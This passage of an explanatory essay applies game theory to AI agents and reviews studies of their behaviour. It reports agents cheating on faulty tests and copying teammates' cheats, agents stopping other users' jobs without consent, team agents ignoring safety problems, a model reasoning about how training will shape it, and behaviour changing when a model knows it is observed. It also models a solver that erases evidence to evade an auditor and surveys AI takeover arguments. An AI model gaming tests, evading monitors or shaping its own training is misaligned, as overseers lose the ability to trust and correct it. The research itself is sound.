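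*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, another 2026 experiment, suggests the same cause. Nine agents shared two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If each agent chose independently with the best possible probability, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average. With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about as often in one case as in the other. A mixed equilibrium requires players to randomise independently, which copies of one model may not do if they see the same information.

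### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also influence one another by example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reported 17 preregistered experiments in November 2026 with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments, include these:

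| What the agent knew | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Only the task and the rules** | 7% |
| **Code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted** | 44% |
| **A teammate had cheated and the system had accepted it** | 96% |
| **An audit had later reversed that acceptance** | 68% |
| **A teammate had cheated and an AI reviewer had rejected it** | 34% |

A player who wanted only to have its work accepted would cheat as soon as it learned that passing the tests was enough, but would have no reason to copy a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. A player who wanted only to follow instructions would never cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna fits neither description. Claude Opus 5.5 fits the second, since it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

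Vaid suggests that a teammate's example may act as permission to cheat, or may simply show the agent how. The second explanation accounts for part of the effect, since cheating by lone agents rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60 when they saw a working cheat with no indication of who had written it. But agents copied the same code at different rates depending on how it was labeled, so permission seems to matter too. The equilibrium account of reward hacking, in which an agent responds to a fixed evaluator, leaves out the influence of other agents.

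In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. The cheating didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

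Such influence is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents in one swarm probably found a message board with undesirable suggestions only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Duclaux and colleagues cite other reports from 2026 of agents helping one another to their own detriment.

### Teams with a common goal

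In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (November 2026) found that teams of Claude models often behaved less safely than a single copy, even though agents on the same team should have no conflict of interest. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

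Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most 5 for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

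Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and more likely to ignore, excuse or pass on problems they found. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

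Players who maximise payoffs can also each leave a check to the others. Suppose each of nine agents loses ten units of payoff if a problem is missed, and any agent that checks loses one unit. A lone agent would always check. With nine, in one equilibrium each agent checks 25% of the time, and about 7.5% of the time nobody does. In other equilibria one particular agent always checks, and naming that agent in advance would help the group reach one of these.

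That fits the most effective remedy, appointing a safety lead with authority over the whole project and having the manager write a safety specification. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. But the experiment gave agents no payoff for saving effort, and Srinivasan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that models learn in training to stay within their assigned task.

### One agent for each user

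Conflicts of interest return when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent serving everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could talk to each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, and a single agent achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

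A payoff-maximising agent that cared only about its own user would start that user's jobs quickly and stop other people's jobs if it could do so without retaliation. The GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink others' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. But many agents did nothing at all, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. An agent that never acts gets nothing done for its own user, so its inaction is not the self-interested defection that a Prisoner's Dilemma describes.

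Other failures involved timing. When agents shared a food order or a booking, the agent that completed it had usually been sent the relevant request, but had that request in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the cases, compared with 46% for rerunning them without the rule. In the terms of delegation games, these losses came at least partly from limited capability, and better-aligned goals alone would not have prevented them.

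### Thinking about training as a player would

A model that cares about what happens after training has a reason to consider how its present actions will change it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of the safety organisation Apollo Research reported such reasoning in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in their paper *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They had not tried to elicit it, and the tasks didn't mention training. The model sometimes reasoned that a misaligned action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

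The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A model could use the same reasoning to protect goals they don't want, by behaving well in training to avoid being changed. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably came from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training, or even for a negative reward. A player that wanted only a high reward would not ask for a low one, so these requests fit better with a player that has preferences about its future behaviour. Models can also misjudge the game they are in. OpenAI notes that a model may recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

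Such examples show that models can reason strategically about training, but not how often this reasoning determines what they do. A model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

### Imitation, wording and helpfulness

Language models learn from human writing, so they may be imitating people instead of working out the best strategy. Tit for tat is common in that writing, which may be why it appeared so readily in the programs Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied. Vaid compares the spread of cheating to people's tendency to break rules they see others break. But imitation alone doesn't explain why agents avoided the road that people took, or why cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, which suggests that later training matters a great deal.

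Wording also affects how agents play, although a payoff-maximising player should make the same move however the game is described. Affonso reduced the problem by giving the moves neutral names such as "Option J". When Vaid told agents that the test was known to be faulty, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44%, but among GPT-5.6 Luna agents it fell only from 95% to 81%.

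Some apparent sensitivity to wording may be strategic. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 could have cheated less because it expected a penalty for cheating while observed, but it could also have taken the line as a reminder to behave well.

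Training for helpfulness could explain why Claude models cooperate in the last round, why Opus 5 left other people's jobs alone, and why programmers in teams kept to their own modules. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Luna broke an explicit rule once a teammate had done so. Cooperation also isn't a fixed feature of language models. When Piche and colleagues trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning, the models became greedy, much as the theory of self-interested players predicts.

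## Which assumptions do all these models share, and where do they fail?

Every game described so far assumes that agents have stable payoffs, that there is a definite principal, that the players know the game and reach an equilibrium, and that nobody can act outside the rules. Where these assumptions fail, the theorems are still true but no longer apply.

### Describing an agent as if it had payoffs

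Game theorists can model an AI system's choices without assuming that it wants anything. If the system can compare any two outcomes, and never prefers A to B and B to C but C to A, they can give each outcome a number so that the system always picks the outcome with the higher number. Games that involve chance need more than a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet two further conditions will choose among gambles as if it were maximising expected utility. Small changes in probability must not cause sudden jumps in preference, and adding the same chance of a third outcome to both gambles must not reverse the choice.

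Bergemann and colleagues defend this "as if" reading by comparing a mechanism designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without knowing how the human brain produces choices. They expect AI systems to choose more consistently because of the pressure to make these systems economically valuable.

Inconsistent preferences can also lose an agent money. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an agent can avoid such losses without ranking every option, as long as it refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. They add that consistency alone predicts little, since even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function. Describing an agent as maximising utility is useful only if payoffs measured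 in one situation predict its choices in another.

### How consistent are AI systems' choices?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

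In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. On average, models followed this rule across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a model trained only to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 54.1% to 74.3%, but the larger GPT-5.4 scored lower than Mini both with and without it.

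The models usually recognised the better version when they compared two versions directly, so their choices contradicted their own judgments. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as failure, and most curves did rise overall. But a model whose choices never change also passes. Claude Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, so its high score may partly mean that the improvements made little difference to its choices.

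One explanation for such contradictions is that a language model has several rankings and switches between them. Suppose it ranks three options A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B, equally often. Each ranking is consistent, but the model will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices of seven models better than one noisy ranking. In dilemmas about a runaway car, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

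The same analysis found several rankings when some models compared the populations of cities, where only one ranking is right, so some of the inconsistency may come from ignorance. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found little evidence that models switch between rankings. No model in that study was consistent on all 12 sets of moral scenarios, but most choices fitted a single ranking.

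Game theory can model an agent with several rankings of outcomes by treating each ranking as a possible type, as Harsanyi did with private information. This works if the agent keeps one ranking for the whole game. If it draws a new one every round, the threat of future punishment may not deter it, because it defects under one ranking and is punished under another.

Even a consistent ranking may not show what an agent will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to some of seven models' choices, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest. They then had the models write essays, translations and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model won. AI judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is no better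 than chance. The models had room to improve, since work done after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work done without one. They may not have believed the sponsor would pay, although their work did get worse when the outcome was harmful. A principal who learns an agent's preferences by asking it to choose may therefore offer it rewards that have no effect.

### Can one ranking represent what people value?

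The models all assume that a utility function can represent the principal's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the resulting approach to alignment "preferentist" and argue that people's values don't always fit on one scale. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding $100 to one would make it better, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

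If a person has not yet formed a preference between two options, an agent that assigns its own values to them has a reason to steer the person towards one. A general assistant could also steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy, if it earns more reward for those. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by building agents that rank outcomes within each task but not across tasks, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do so at scale. They also propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected, instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

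*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises methods for training language models on human preferences because they treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. AI systems that estimate a person's payoffs add inconsistencies of their own. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested such relations in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

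The best defence of a single payoff is that many tasks are narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context. These difficulties don't arise for the principal who wants some files deleted, but they do for one who delegates her career decisions.

### Who is the principal?

LaCroix argues that a system can only be aligned with someone in particular, not aligned in general. In one of his examples, a system trained on arrest records is used to decide where to send police patrols. These records are a better measure of where police have patrolled than of where crimes occur. The system sends patrols to districts that are already heavily policed, the patrols make more arrests there, and the next version sends even more. The police department may be satisfied with its agent even though the system harms the residents, who have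 the least say in it.

A game theorist can reply that the theory works for any principal, so one could analyse the same system with the residents as principals. This assumes that a group has payoffs in the way a person does, which may not be true. If three residents rank three policies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Averaging the residents' payoffs avoids the cycle, but someone has to decide how much each resident's payoffs count.

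LaCroix expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and serve more people who disagree. By contrast, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a precise target, and few people have a direct stake in it. Some philosophers propose that people who disagree about values could still agree on a fair procedure for choosing an AI system's goals. LaCroix replies that the chosen goals could still be badly specified or hard to monitor, and that people with more power and expertise would influence the procedure more.

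### Which equilibrium, and can anyone find it?

Suppose two companies' AI agents have to exchange data in one of two formats, and each company prefers its own:

| | Column uses A | Column uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row uses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both agents using A is one equilibrium, and both using B is another. In a third, each agent uses its own company's format two thirds of the time. The formats then match only four times in nine, and each agent averages 2/3, which is less than it would get if both always used the other company's format. Nash's definition doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. If Row uses A, as in the first equilibrium, and Column uses B, as in the second, both get nothing.

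It therefore matters whether a theorem holds in every equilibrium or only shows that a good one exists. The guarantee that Collina and colleagues proved for users of competing AI models holds in every equilibrium, but the peer scores that Bergemann and colleagues designed also allow equilibria in which agents lie.

Players also have to find an equilibrium. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this is computationally intractable for most games. One method for two-player games is to guess which moves each player sometimes uses, then solve for the probabilities. With 50 moves each, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations to try. Two-player constant-sum games are much easier to solve once the payoff table is given, but the table for a debate would need a row for every possible plan of argument.

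In many simple games, players reach equilibrium by adjusting to one another until nobody wants to change. Defenders of the theory often argue that players therefore don't have to calculate anything. But a computer could simulate these adjustments, so they can't lead to equilibrium quickly in every game unless equilibria are also easy to compute. Where play hasn't settled, a result about equilibrium may be of little use for predicting what agents will do next.

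### When the agent can break the rules

A Nash equilibrium accounts only for the moves that the modeller has listed. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguished the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. He rejected some economists' argument that an equilibrium enforces itself since nobody gains by deviating alone. A player who gains nothing from any other legal move, he argued, may still gain from an illegal one.

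In the earlier game between a solver and an auditor, the auditor kept the solver honest by committing to check 26% of answers, because the solver's expected loss from cheating was slightly more than its gain of 1. Suppose the solver can also erase the evidence, which reduces its payoff by 0.5. Cheating then yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the solver cheats even though the auditor keeps its commitment. The principal could appoint a second monitor to protect the evidence, but someone would then have to watch that monitor.

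Hurwicz thought societies often escape this regress. Some rules need only a physical barrier, such as a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a parking lot by the wrong exit. Others hold because some judges and officials believe in them and will discipline corrupt subordinates. But a player who normally obeys the law may stop gaining from obedience when everyone else breaks the law, so rules that restrain one agent may fail to restrain a group.

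A modeller can include any illegal move she thinks of, as Hurwicz does in his framework. But a more capable agent may find moves she hasn't thought of, including ways to influence the people or systems that enforce the rules.

### Do cleverer agents cost their principals more?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that research on agency gives little support to fears of an AI catastrophe. He was answering Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, accumulate influence and eventually leave people unable to regain control. Economists measure part of the cost of delegation by agency rents, which an agent earns because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. In the project example near the beginning, the agent's rent was 1.

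Hanson pointed out that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the rents those agents earn are typically "limited and modest". In these models, trouble depends on hidden information, noisy results and agents' ability to coordinate, but not on how intelligent the agents are. He wrote that it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would be worse off with cleverer ones. He placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

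Critics replied that the models also assume a perfectly rational principal. A search of the literature and conversations with specialists turned up only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The principal also usually knows every action the agent could take, and a court enforces the contract. And rents don't measure what an agent later does with its gains. Advisers have sometimes deposed child monarchs, which standard agency models don't include among an agent's options. (To learn whether the gap in ability was to blame, one would have to compare how often advisers deposed adult rulers.)

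Adding an unforeseen action to a model is easy, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If the agent in the project example can fake success at a cost of 0.5, it will do so, because it keeps 2 of the 2.5 bonus, compared with 1 for working. But the modeller chooses whether the principal then loses 10 or 10,000. Hanson wasn't persuaded by objections of this kind, because one can say of any body of theory that it doesn't cover every combination of assumptions.

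Several recent models drop some of these assumptions. Rauba and colleagues consider an AI supervisor that knows less than the agents it directs. Fudenberg and Liang allow for an AI system whose goal rewards cannot change. In both Goldstein's model of war and Salib and Goldstein's model of conflict, no court can enforce a promise of peace.

Bergemann and colleagues assume the least about what the principal knows, because she may not know the agent's goals, abilities or information. In one of their examples, a weak monitor can see how biased a stronger agent is, but not which action is right. The monitor chooses the agent's rewards from a menu the human designed. With the right menu, the agent does what the human wants, even if the monitor is biased too and the human doesn't know by how much. But the human still has to commit to the rules and know the full range of possible actions.

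In their example of capped permissions, the limit on the principal's loss depends on enforcement. She can always permit only the action 0.5, so she never has to lose more than about 0.083 on average, however clever or biased the agent is. This agrees with Hanson's expectation of modest losses. But if the agent can ignore the restriction, her loss is the square of its bias, so she loses 100 if it overshoots by 10.
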